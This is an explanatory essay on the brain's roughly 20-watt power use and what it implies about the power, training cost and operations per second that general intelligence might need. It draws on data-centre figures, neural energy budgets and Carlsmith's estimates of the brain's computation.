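# The Human Brain's Twenty Watts as Evidence that General Intelligence Can Be Cheap

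## The argument from the brain's twenty watts

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly what a light bulb uses. The data centres that train and serve the largest AI systems can draw tens of millions of times as much. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle as the biggest site as of November 2026, with a computing hardware capacity of about 1,037 megawatts (a megawatt is a million watts). Colossus 2 is second, with about 946 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

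Some people infer from this contrast that AI could be far cheaper than it is now. General intelligence, meaning the ability to learn and do more or less the full range of human mental work, can evidently run on 20 watts, so perhaps someone will find a way to run it on a few ordinary chips. Whether they are right matters because many proposals for governing AI assume that building a powerful system takes a huge, expensive and visible data centre. Those proposals would fail if a small group could build such a system without one. Others conclude from the same two numbers that AI is nowhere near the brain.

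### Watts, neurons and operations

Watts measure power, the rate at which something uses energy. One watt is one joule per second, and a joule is about the energy it takes to lift an apple by a metre. A 20-watt brain uses 1.7 million joules a day, or 0.48 kilowatt-hours, the unit used on electricity bills. The total energy used by a cluster of computers drawing 100 megawatts depends on how long it runs.

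The brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. A neuron receives signals from other neurons through junctions called synapses, and when their combined effect crosses a threshold, it fires a brief electrical pulse called a spike. Riaz (2026), in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*, gives two reasons why this arrangement uses little energy: the brain spends energy only where something is happening, and it stores memory in the strength of its synapses, so it does not have to fetch data from elsewhere as an ordinary chip does. According to Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, a neuron in the areas that handle learning, memory and decisions has potential inputs from about 10,000 others and is silent most of the time.

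Artificial neural networks loosely copy this. In place of synapses they have parameters, numbers that determine how strongly one unit affects the next. A large model has many billions of them. Training is the computation that sets the parameters, adjusting them gradually to reduce the model's errors on enormous amounts of data. Running the model, called inference, means using the finished parameters to answer a question or do a task. A brain does both at once, which is one reason comparisons between brains and models are easy to get wrong.

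Computing work is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on two numbers. The size of a whole computation is given in FLOP, and its speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), just as energy is given in joules and power in watts, or joules per second. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s for a million seconds, about twelve days, does 10^21 FLOP. Neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic, so any FLOP/s figure for the brain is an estimate of equivalent computation, and published estimates differ by several orders of magnitude.

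### The premises and four conclusions

Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. The human brain is generally intelligent and runs on about 20 watts.
2. The brain is a physical system, and its intelligence comes from processing information, which other hardware can do too.
3. The largest AI systems depend on data centres that draw hundreds of megawatts.
4. Therefore the power that AI uses today is far above the least that general intelligence requires.

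The premise about data centres matters less to the argument than its prominence suggests. If there were no data centres, the brain would still be proof that 20 watts can be enough for general intelligence. The comparison with data centres shows how large the gap is, which gives the impression that there is a great deal of room to improve. The conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because it concerns the least power needed on *some* substrate, meaning the physical hardware that carries out a computation. Living tissue is the only substrate known to support general intelligence on 20 watts.

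People draw at least four conclusions from the brain's twenty watts. The most modest is that general intelligence is physically possible at low power. Billions of people demonstrate this, and the point extends to artificial systems if nothing about a naturally grown brain is indispensable. Even determined sceptics accept it. In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, Stiefel and Coggan (2023) argue that present-day semiconductors cannot achieve general intelligence at such low power, but they do not think it impossible in principle. They suggest that large organic molecules in some multi-level arrangement might compute as efficiently as a brain.

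A stronger claim is that general intelligence can run on digital chips using little power. This requires an extra premise about how much power silicon needs to do the work of neurons. The power drawn would be the number of operations per second multiplied by the energy each one uses. Assuming a round trillionth of a joule per operation, a mind that needs 10^15 FLOP/s would draw a kilowatt, about as much as a microwave oven. One that needs 10^18 would draw a megawatt, and one that needs 10^21 would draw a gigawatt, as much as the whole of New Carlisle. The brain's 20 watts are therefore weak evidence for the claim without an estimate of how many operations would replace what the brain does. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works from neuroscience, thinks the number is low enough for a single gaming GPU.

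Even if the brain's computing power is low, creating the right software to match its abilities might be very hard. Joseph Carlsmith makes this objection, in his report on the brain's computing power for Open Philanthropy, to older forecasts that dated human-level AI by the year when computers would match the brain. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who made the best-known of these forecasts, both recognised the problem and offered further arguments to address it. The objection is more specific for machine learning, because a developer needs hardware to train the system as well as to run it. Training involves running the system many times. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, trained on about 5 million games.

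Some therefore make a separate claim, that general intelligence can be cheap to *train* on digital chips, and they again cite people as evidence. A comment under the forum post *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* puts the energy needed to train a brilliant human mind at 3 megawatt-hours at most, about what a 20-watt brain uses in 17 years, and the cost at no more than $30. At a more ordinary ten cents per kilowatt-hour it would cost $300, which barely weakens the argument. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, likewise write that brains learn over a lifetime on orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems. This evidence supports cheap training on chips only if engineers can find a learning method about as good as the brain's, the method runs well on chips, and whatever a newborn brain has inherited from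 evolution is either small or easy to supply by design.

The boldest conclusion is that a small group could find the method. Energy figures bear on this only indirectly, because a method that takes little energy to run can still be very hard to discover. Evolution found it blindly, which limits how hard the problem can be, but that limit is very high. Hoogland (2022), in *No human brains are not much more efficient than computers*, put the computation behind the evolution of social insects at between 10^38 and 10^44 FLOP, against roughly 3 × 10^23 for training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Human researchers can surely search more cleverly than evolution, but the small-group conclusion depends on how much more cleverly, and on whether they can do it without a large budget for experiments. Neither can be inferred from the brain's 20 watts.

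### Soares and Ó hÉigeartaigh

In May 2026, Nate Soares compared 500 million watts with the brain's 20. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, replied that compute will remain a constraint for a while.

Soares's ratio of 25 million to one uses a figure of 500 megawatts. That is fair for a frontier data centre, or even low, since the largest sites have about twice that, but it looks high for one training run. Poleg's chart in *Frontier training power draw*, which uses Epoch AI's estimates, put the largest known run at just over 100 megawatts in August 2026, although the data are sparse and a bigger run could be missing. Epoch AI also warns that its site figures are for capacity, which a facility may not always use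 in full, and that one site may handle many jobs at once. Using 100 megawatts lowers the ratio to 5 million to one, but this fivefold difference should not change anyone's view of the argument.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's reply is compatible with all three premises and with the conclusion. One can accept that a 20-watt intelligence is possible and still expect that, for some years, whoever has the most chips will have the best AI. Current trends mostly support that expectation. The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, while the demand for computation grows faster. At that rate, a tenfold gain in efficiency takes about seven years, and a 25-million-fold gain would take about fifty. Anyone who expects the gap to close soon must expect better algorithms to close it, or think that much of the gap is an artefact of the comparison.

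The growing demand for power to train AI is weaker evidence than it seems that general intelligence needs a lot of power. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* forecasts that the largest training runs will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, but it also notes that training has so far grown while algorithms have steadily become more efficient. Companies have kept buying chips even as they learned to do more with each one, so their spending shows how much computing they find worth buying, which may be much more than the task requires.

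Compute could also hold back the search for a better method. Epoch AI reckoned that AI's power demand was split about equally between training, experiments and running models, so experiments are a big item. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* models the matter with a formula from economics, in which the pace of software progress Y depends on research labour L and compute K. With equal weights on the two inputs it reads

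Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ expresses how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, extra researchers with a fixed stock of compute run into a ceiling. Take ρ = −0.2, a value that Forethought uses as an illustration, and start with K and L both at 1: the ceiling is 32 times the starting pace, however many researchers join. The ceiling moves in proportion to K, so a group with a thousandth of a laboratory's compute could never exceed about 3% of that laboratory's starting pace. That is bad news for small groups if the formula holds at such extremes, which is doubtful. It describes a steady flow of improvements, and a single good idea may need very little compute to find.

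### A cluster and a person

Hoogland complained in 2022 that people tend to compare the energy it takes to train a large model with the power it takes to run a waking brain, two quantities with different units. Soares fixed the units by comparing watts with watts, but the things compared are still unlike. The cluster may be training a model for millions of people to use, or answering very many of them at once, while the brain is already educated and is doing one person's thinking.

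*Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) collects figures from OpenAI, Google and Epoch AI of between 0.24 and 0.34 watt-hours for an ordinary chatbot exchange. At 0.3 watt-hours, an exchange uses as much energy as a brain does in 54 seconds. A 500-megawatt cluster that used all its power for such exchanges would produce about 1.7 billion answers an hour, so it would be fairer to compare the cluster with a very large group of people than with one person.

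The energy used in training can be divided up in a similar way. A run that draws 100 megawatts for 100 days uses 240 million kilowatt-hours. If 100 million people then use the model, each person's share is 2.4 kilowatt-hours, which is what a brain uses in five days. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has defended AI's energy use by saying that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", as Afifi-Sabet (2026) reports in *Quote of the day by Sam Altman*. He is right that the waking brain's 20 watts leave out the earlier years of learning. People disagree about what else to count as human training. Hoogland counted the whole of evolution, but a commenter on the post thought that a single lifetime of learning, around a billion seconds, was the better match.

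Dividing the training energy by the number of users makes sense for measuring how much energy AI uses per unit of service. It doesn't help a small group that wants to train its own model, because the group has to pay for the entire run before it has a first copy. The run in the example still uses 80,000 times the 3 megawatt-hours of one human upbringing.

### The sceptics' twenty watts

Stiefel and Coggan use the brain's low power consumption to argue that advanced AI is impractical on present chips. They put the brain's consumption at 12 watts and estimate what a computer would need to match the brain from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts, and one second of brain activity took more than eight hours. Scaled up to the number of neurons in a human brain, the simulation would need 2.7 gigawatts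 and run about 30,000 times slower than real time. After correcting for speed, they conclude that the brain is 2.7 × 10^13 times as efficient as silicon. A machine three times as capable as one human would then need about 10^15 watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

The arithmetic gives the power needed to imitate cells, ion channels and molecules on a digital computer. Simulating a light bulb atom by atom would also take vastly more power than the bulb. Stiefel and Coggan anticipate this objection. They agree that a machine need not copy the brain's exact structure, and they allow a thousandfold reduction for one that does not, but they insist that it must carry out the same amount of computation, and they count much of the cell's molecular activity as computation. Their estimate depends mainly on that last assumption, because if most of the molecular machinery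 is there to keep the cell alive and the signals flowing, the figure is too high by many orders of magnitude. They also rule out in advance that success at a limited task, such as writing text, could count as evidence of human-like intelligence, which makes the estimate hard to test against existing AI systems.

Chiel and colleagues, who again include Coggan, repeat the estimate and add that the brain uses less than a millionth of the power of the largest supercomputer, which "does not yet approximate human intelligence". They see the gap as a sign that brain-inspired hardware and software could save energy, and they want more research on both. Tim Dettmers, a researcher on efficient AI computation, argued in an older forum comment that the brain packs in computation far more densely than any classical computer people will ever design. He said that silicon built that densely would overheat,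 and that even with perfect cooling nobody could manufacture it, because stacking just a few layers of memory already ruins too many chips. His December 2025 essay goes further. OODA Loop's *Why AGI will not happen* summarizes it as arguing that talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI) ignores the physical limits of computation.

Both sides can cite the same ratio of total power because it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from hardware, algorithms or mismatched comparisons. Chips may spend more energy on each operation than the brain does, and AI methods may need more operations to learn or do the same thing. Some of the ratio also comes from comparing unlike things, such as one person's brain and a service for millions. If the brain's advantage is mostly in its hardware, existing chips cannot have it and the sceptics have a point. If it is mostly in the algorithm, a better algorithm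 could appear at any time and run on chips that people already own.

In the comments under Hoogland's post, Hoogland and a commenter disagreed about whether the brain's efficiency bears on how far away AGI is. Hoogland said that if brains really were much more efficient than computers, AGI would seem further away, with more theoretical breakthroughs still to come. The commenter asked whether an announcement by Intel of transistors ten times as efficient should then make AGI seem closer and the missing theory smaller, and thought it plainly should not, or only very indirectly. Hoogland gave the example of bats, which can detect timing differences of 10 nanoseconds although neurons fire at most about 100 times a second. On this view, great efficiency is a sign of clever circuitry, which AI might be missing.

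There is also disagreement about how quickly machines would improve after matching the brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of Soares's institute, argued in 2021 that biology is "simply not that efficient" and that an AGI could in principle compute far more efficiently than a brain. Jacob Cannell quotes and rejects this passage in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. In an earlier post, *Brain efficiency much more than you wanted to know*, he explains why the brain's efficiency matters. If the brain is about six orders of magnitude short of the practical physical limits, hardware could keep improving for perhaps two decades after matching it, and AI might compress those decades into a much shorter time. If the brain is already close to the limits, matching it will use up most of the available improvement, and later progress will be slower.

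## Measuring the brain's power use and choosing what to count

Physiologists calculate the brain's power use indirectly, from the fuel it takes from the blood, which is almost entirely glucose, and the oxygen it uses to burn that fuel. They measure how much blood flows through the brain and how much glucose and oxygen the blood loses as it passes through. To see which regions use the most glucose, they can inject a radioactive form of it. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025) explain in *The metabolic costs of cognition* that brain cells take up this form as usual but cannot finish breaking it down, so it stays in the cells, where a PET (positron emission tomography) scanner can detect it.

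### From glucose to watts

Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, uses a median of 77 milligrams of glucose a minute for the whole brain of a young adult. Burning a milligram of glucose completely releases about 15.6 joules, so the conversion is

77 mg/min × 15.6 J/mg ≈ 1,200 J/min = 20 J/s = 20 W

Estimates based on oxygen consumption are slightly lower than those based on glucose. A 1.4-kilogram brain consumes about 49 millilitres of oxygen a minute, according to *Synapses*, a review of where the brain uses energy. Each millilitre releases about 21 joules when it burns glucose, so the brain uses about 17 watts, the same figure that Jamadar and colleagues give. The difference may partly be because the brain turns some glucose into other molecules instead of burning it.

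Many people estimate the brain's power use at 20 watts by assuming that the body uses about 100 watts and the brain uses a fifth of that. *Power of a Human Brain*, a web page that collects published figures, derives 20 watts from several books this way. The method is a little imprecise because the brain's one-fifth share applies to the body at rest. A resting 70-kilogram body consumes about 250 millilitres of oxygen a minute, which corresponds to roughly 85 watts, and a fifth of that is 17 watts. Someone who eats 2,400 kilocalories a day averages 116 watts, but much of the energy used above the resting rate goes to the muscles.

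Some figures are nearer 10 watts because they fit a smaller brain. For Discover's *You're a Dim Bulb*, Bill Leonard, an expert on brain evolution at Northwestern University, checked the popular figure of 10 watts and found that it would support a brain of about a kilogram, at the low end of the human range. He put an average brain at about 15 watts. Other figures cover only the cortex, the folded outer layer that does most of what people call thinking. In *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, Herculano-Houzel (2011) multiplied a fixed energy use per neuron by the cortex's 16 billion neurons and got 249 kilocalories a day, or 12 watts. Lennie estimated that the cortex uses 44% of the brain's glucose, which comes to 9 watts.

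The brain's power figure also depends on whether one counts the energy in its fuel or the energy its cells capture from that fuel. Cells make 30 to 32 molecules of ATP, which directly powers their machinery, from each molecule of glucose. If a mole of ATP releases about 50 kilojoules, as *Energy demands of diverse spiking cells from the neocortex, hippocampus, and thalamus* assumes, 20 watts of glucose yields about 11 watts of ATP, and the rest becomes heat. The fuel figure is better for comparisons with computers, because the power a computer draws from the wall also includes the losses in its power supply.

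### Where the energy goes

A neuron spends most of its energy pumping sodium out and potassium in, which maintains a voltage across its membrane called the resting potential. Every signal lets some of the ions flow back, and the pumps have to restore them. In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, Attwell and Laughlin (2001) estimated the energy used for signaling by counting these ions, mostly from measurements on rodents. Grey matter is the tissue that contains the cell bodies and most of the synapses.

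Attwell and Laughlin estimated that a single spike lets in a little over a billion sodium ions. The pumps remove three ions for each ATP, so the spike uses about 380 million ATP. It also makes about 2,000 synapses release a packet of glutamate, the main signalling chemical, which uses another 330 million, mostly for pumping out the ions that then enter the receiving neurons. They multiplied this ATP use by the number of neurons and by an average of four spikes a second, then added the ATP needed to maintain resting potentials and an allowance for the cell's general upkeep. The total was 40 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, in the middle of the measured range of 33 to 50. This is good agreement for a sum built from individual ions, but it depends on the firing rate. Four spikes a second was the top of their range of 1.5 to 4, and at 1.5, with everything else unchanged, the total would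 have been about 24.

Attwell and Laughlin put spikes at 47% of the energy used for signalling, the effects of glutamate on receiving neurons at 34% and resting potentials at 13%. Later work ranked the effects of glutamate above spikes. Attwell and Laughlin had assumed that a spike lets in four times the theoretical minimum of sodium, as in the giant axon of the squid, but *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reviews measurements showing only 25% more than the minimum. According to *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, the early budgets probably also underestimated how often synapses release their chemical. Jamadar and colleagues now attribute 49% of grey matter's energy use to synaptic transmission, 20% to resting potentials, 11% to housekeeping and 9% to spikes, with the rest going on calcium and on recycling the signalling chemicals. In white matter,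 which is the brain's long-distance wiring, resting potentials and housekeeping together take 82%.

While these budgets sort energy by what cells do, Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, sorted it by purpose. They wanted to test whether neurons compute as many bits per joule as they can, so they needed to know how much energy computation alone uses. Balasubramanian (2021), in *Brain power*, describes communication as moving information unchanged from one place to another, as the optic nerve does, and computation as turning inputs into a different output. Levy and Calvert treat each neuron as estimating something from its inputs and sending the estimate onward in the timing of its spikes. They therefore count the processing inside the receiving neuron as computation, and the spikes and chemical release that carry the result onward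 as communication. In 2020 they estimated that computation in the cortex uses 0.2 watts and long-distance communication over 20 times as much. In the version published in 2021, the figures were 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for communication, or 35 times as much.

That ratio is hard to reconcile with a budget in which half of grey matter's energy powers currents in receiving neurons, since the computing takes place in those currents. By Lennie's figures, the human cortex uses about 4.7 watts of ATP. Half of that is over 2 watts, more than 20 times Levy and Calvert's 0.1 watts. Much of the disagreement is probably about how often neurons fire, because each spike sets off currents at thousands of synapses.

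### How often neurons can afford to fire

Lennie adapted the rodent energy budget to humans. An average human cortical neuron has about 17,500 synapses and 2.5 times as much wiring as a rodent's, so Lennie estimated that one spike uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules, 3.3 times as many as in a rat. About half of the cortex's energy goes to processes unrelated to signalling and 38% to maintaining resting potentials, which leaves 13% for spikes and everything they trigger. That is enough for each of the cortex's 19 billion neurons to fire an average of 0.16 spikes per second, or about one every six seconds.

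The estimate is sensitive to errors in the brain's other energy uses, because Lennie calculates the energy for spikes by subtracting those much larger amounts. If maintaining resting potentials takes 20% less energy than Lennie thought, the rate rises to about 0.27 spikes per second. Correcting the energy estimate for sodium entry has a smaller effect, raising the rate to a little over 0.2, since most of the energy for a spike is used at synapses. Even with generous assumptions that all push the rate up, Lennie reached only 0.94. An average of 1.8 would need more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and an average of 13 would need more than the whole body uses. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) concludes that cortical neurons are unlikely to average much more than one spike per second. Any estimate of the brain's operations per second that multiplies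 the number of synapses by the firing rate has to stay within this limit.

Individual neurons can still fire up to 100 times a second for short periods if most others stay quiet. If ten spikes in a fifth of a second count as a strong signal, the cortex has enough energy for only about 1 in 312 neurons to send one at any given time.

Lennie's low rate also brings the two budgets closer together. At 0.16 spikes a second, the currents in receiving neurons would use about 0.3 watts of ATP across the cortex, close to Levy and Calvert's first estimate of 0.2. If cortical neurons really fire so rarely, computation in their sense probably takes well under a watt. The exact ratio of 35 deserves less trust because it changed so much between two versions of the same paper.

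### Hard thought and the resting brain

Concentrating hardly raises the brain's power use. Jamadar and colleagues put the increase during demanding tasks at about 5%, or one watt on a base of 20. Raichle, in *The restless brain* (2015), gives a similar figure, often less than 5%, and notes that Louis Sokoloff, Seymour Kety and their colleagues first observed more than 50 years earlier that tasks barely change the total. Use within a single region can change much more. Measurements cited by Lennie show that glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about half when a person goes from darkness to a rich flickering pattern. Some regions that are busy at rest become less active during tasks.

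An estimate of the power a mind needs should include the brain's whole 20 watts, not just the single watt that a hard problem adds. Much of the resting activity is useful work, such as consolidating memories, and some of it keeps networks ready to respond. Jamadar and colleagues describe modelling work in which a much quieter brain would save energy but be slow to start on a task. A person also cannot switch the brain off between problems.

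### Where to draw the boundary

How much else to count depends on the question. The table compares the power used within several boundaries with that of Soares's 500-megawatt cluster. The last two rows divide all the energy that people use, including fuel for transport, heating and industry, by the number of people.

| What is counted | Power | Number that 500 MW could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the cortex (Levy and Calvert, 2021 version) | 0.1 W | 5 billion |
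| The cortex | 9 W | 56 million |
| The whole brain | 20 W | 25 million |
| The whole body | 100 W | 5 million |
| A person's share of world energy use | about 2,400 W | about 200,000 |
| A person's share of US energy use | about 9,000 W | about 55,000 |

Counting only the active part of the cortex makes sense for measuring the energy used by information processing itself. The matching figure for a chip would then cover only its arithmetic, which accounts for a small part of the chip's energy use. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), while fetching them from memory can take some 64,000 times as much. Comparing 0.1 watts of neural computation with a chip's full power would make the brain look 200 times better than the 20-watt comparison does, only because the two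 figures count different things.

The whole brain is the natural counterpart of a processor with its memory and internal wiring. Its energy use includes resting potentials and upkeep, which neurons need in order to compute, and physiologists can measure it more directly than that of any part. One could also count the whole body, because a brain cannot run alone. The heart and lungs supply it with oxygen, the gut and liver supply it with glucose, and the blood carries away its heat, much as a computer's power supply and fans support its processor. Counting the whole body multiplies the human figure by five, but this overstates the support a brain needs, because a body also digests food for its own use, moves about and fights infections. In early childhood the brain alone can take up to half of the body's energy, which complicates estimates of the energy used over a lifetime of learning.

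The widest boundary includes the energy used to grow food, heat homes and get to work. It suits questions about how much energy an economy uses to get a job done, and it makes the human figure 100 to almost 1,000 times that of the brain alone. However, people still eat and heat their homes when a machine takes over their work, so little of that energy would be saved. A fair comparison using this boundary would also have to include the energy used to make the chips, build the data centre and support its staff.

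### A bare brain against a whole data centre

The most common error is to mix these boundaries by comparing the brain alone with a whole data centre, including its cooling. Jamadar and colleagues compare the brain's 17 watts with a computing cluster's 2 megawatts and describe the cluster's draw as up to six orders of magnitude more, but the ratio is about 120,000, or five orders. Chiel and colleagues make the same kind of comparison with the world's largest supercomputer, and Discover's article compares 10 watts for the brain with a gigawatt for a computer.

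Leaving out cooling and power distribution fixes the error but barely changes a ratio in the millions, because they typically add between 10% and 50% to the power used by a data centre's computing hardware. Epoch AI's figure for New Carlisle already leaves them out. Keeping the cooling in and counting the whole body's power use instead reduces Soares's ratio from 25 million to 5 million.

For a small group with its own computers, the relevant quantity is the power one machine draws at the wall while running one copy of a system. The comparable figure for a person is 20 to 100 watts, depending on how much of the body counts as power supply and cooling. A desktop computer with a single gaming GPU draws several hundred watts under load, so by this measure it uses at most a few tens of times as much power as a person.

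## Estimating how many operations per second the brain performs

A gaming computer draws at most a few tens of times as much power as a person, so if it could do a person's thinking, AI could be cheap to run. Whether the computer could do this depends on how many operations per second the thinking takes, and estimating that requires a rule for converting what neurons do into FLOP.

The most detailed estimate comes from Joseph Carlsmith, who has a background in philosophy and consulted more than 30 experts in neuroscience and other fields. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task a human brain can do, such as reviewing a paper for *Nature* within a week. He compares this to planning a brick bridge by studying an existing steel one. The builder can work out how many bricks would do the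 job of that much steel, and may become confident that 100,000 are enough, though a cleverer design might need far fewer. Similarly, we can use the brain to estimate how much computing power would be enough with the right software, but not how much is required or how hard the software would be to write.

### Counting synaptic operations

Carlsmith tries four methods and gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which estimates how much computation it would take to model the brain's signalling well enough to match its abilities. He reasons that a process inside a cell can affect a person's performance only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out most of the cell's chemistry. Stiefel and Coggan count much of that chemistry as computation, which is a major reason their figures are so much higher.

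The calculation starts with synaptic operations, each of which is one spike passing through one synapse. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith uses an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Multiplying these ranges gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic operations per second. For the firing rate, Carlsmith relies mostly on Lennie's energy calculation, which gave 0.16 spikes per second for the cortex, or 0.94 on generous assumptions. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* extends Lennie's result to the whole brain and gets about 0.29, and probably less than 1.82. *More than MACs* (2025), a paper on brain-inspired hardware, uses 0.7 spikes per second with the same range of synapses, which gives 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 synaptic operations per second.

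The top of Carlsmith's range is hard to reconcile with the brain's energy supply, because a neuron with more synapses uses more energy on every spike. Lennie assumed 17,500 synapses on each of 19 billion cortical neurons, or 3.3 × 10^14 in total. Those synapses perform about 5 × 10^13 operations per second if neurons average 0.16 spikes per second, and about 3 × 10^14 if they average 0.94 spikes per second. The rest of the brain would add to this, but a total of 10^15 probably takes more energy than the brain has.

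The next step is to convert synaptic operations into FLOP, and the simplest choice is to count each operation as one FLOP. A spike through a synapse raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength, and a computer can model that by adding one number to another. Most of the estimates Carlsmith cites put the precision of a synapse's strength at about five bits or fewer, so he guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough, compared with the 32 bits used in a standard FLOP.

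Unlike synapses in the simple model, real ones often fail to release their chemical when a spike arrives, and the current they let in rises and decays over several milliseconds. Carlsmith doubts that imitating the random failures would take much computation, because drawing from a simple probability distribution takes few operations and many neural network models leave them out. The shape of the current may matter more, because it affects which incoming spikes add up. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who has made his own estimate of the brain's computing power, budgeted 40 FLOP per spike for modeling it. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP covers that and leaves some room for anything else the simple model omits.

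A model must also compute when each neuron fires. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, which tracks only a voltage that builds up and drains away, takes as few as 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond of simulated time. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the opening and closing of ion channels, takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. Carlsmith allows between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The upper figure is enough for a Hodgkin-Huxley model, which he expects many computational neuroscientists to find unnecessarily detailed.

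| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Average spikes per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Synaptic operations per second | 10^13 | 10^15 |
| FLOP per synaptic operation | 1 | 100 |
| **FLOP/s for synapses** | **10^13** | **10^17** |
| Neurons | 10^11 | 10^11 |
| FLOP/s per neuron for deciding when it fires | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| **FLOP/s for firing** | **10^13** | **10^17** |

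Adding the two parts doubles both ends of the range, but a factor of two is negligible at this level of precision, so the mechanistic estimate is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith thinks the same range plausibly covers learning, partly because many of the changes that store what a person learns are slower than spikes, but he still calls learning a significant source of uncertainty. The brain also signals in other ways, such as through chemicals that spread widely through the tissue, direct electrical contacts between cells, and perhaps glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. He expects these to add little to the total, because each is slower, less common, less precisely aimed or less clearly relevant than ordinary signalling between neurons.

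How much detail a model needs is an open question even for very small nervous systems. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, no simulated worm behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Zanichelli and colleagues report that by 2025 models could reproduce specific behaviours, but still list which biological details matter as a central, unresolved question.

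Because there is so little evidence, experts' answers depend heavily on where they put the burden of proof. Some of the people Carlsmith interviewed start from simple models that have had some success and want a strong reason to add detail, while others start from the neuron's full biological complexity and need to be convinced that anything can be left out.

### Scaling up from the eye and the visual cortex

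The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already roughly do. It then scales up the FLOP/s the computer uses for that job to the whole brain, without modeling neurons.

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computation it would take to match the retina, the thin sheet of neurons at the back of the eye that does the first stage of visual processing. He took the retina's job to be detecting edges and motion, and thought 10^9 calculations per second would be enough. The whole brain is between 1,000 and a million times as big as the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) therefore scales Moravec's figure up to 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain.

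But the retina does more than detect edges and motion. For instance, it anticipates where a moving object will be and adapts to different levels of light. Deep neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully use roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales to 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. The two retina estimates don't overlap. Carlsmith takes the higher one as weak evidence that his mechanistic range is too low, but he also suspects that the networks use many more operations than the retina's tasks require.

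Carlsmith makes another functional estimate from the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, uses about 10^9 FLOP to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, and the classifier would need 10^10 FLOP/s to match that speed. In his middle case, fully matching human ability takes 100 times as much, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and people use 1% of the visual cortex for the task. The visual cortex holds 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the task uses between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the brain. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

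Carlsmith calls his figures for the quality gap and the share of the visual cortex "very made-up". Other values he considers reasonable give answers from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. That range is slightly wider than the mechanistic one and covers nearly the same values. The agreement is mildly reassuring because the two methods share few assumptions, but someone choosing made-up numbers can easily end up with a figure that already seemed sensible.

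### Physical limits and communication

The limit method starts from the brain's 20 watts. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, called the Landauer limit, which is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain can therefore erase at most

20 J/s ÷ (3 × 10^-21 J per bit) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

An ordinary FLOP erases bits, and if each one erased only a single bit, a perfect computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The maximum drops to about 10^21 with 8-bit numbers, and to about 10^19 with the multiplier circuits in current chips. Anders Sandberg, who studies brain emulation, published a higher maximum of 1.6 × 10^22 in 2016, but he used 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, which is less than half the true limit at body temperature.

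This ceiling applies to computers that erase bits as they go, and the brain might not work that way. In theory, a machine can do arbitrarily complex computations while erasing very little. Various experts Carlsmith consulted were nevertheless confident that matching the brain takes far fewer FLOP/s than the number of bits it could erase per second. Carlsmith thinks they are probably right, but he doesn't regard the limit as proof.

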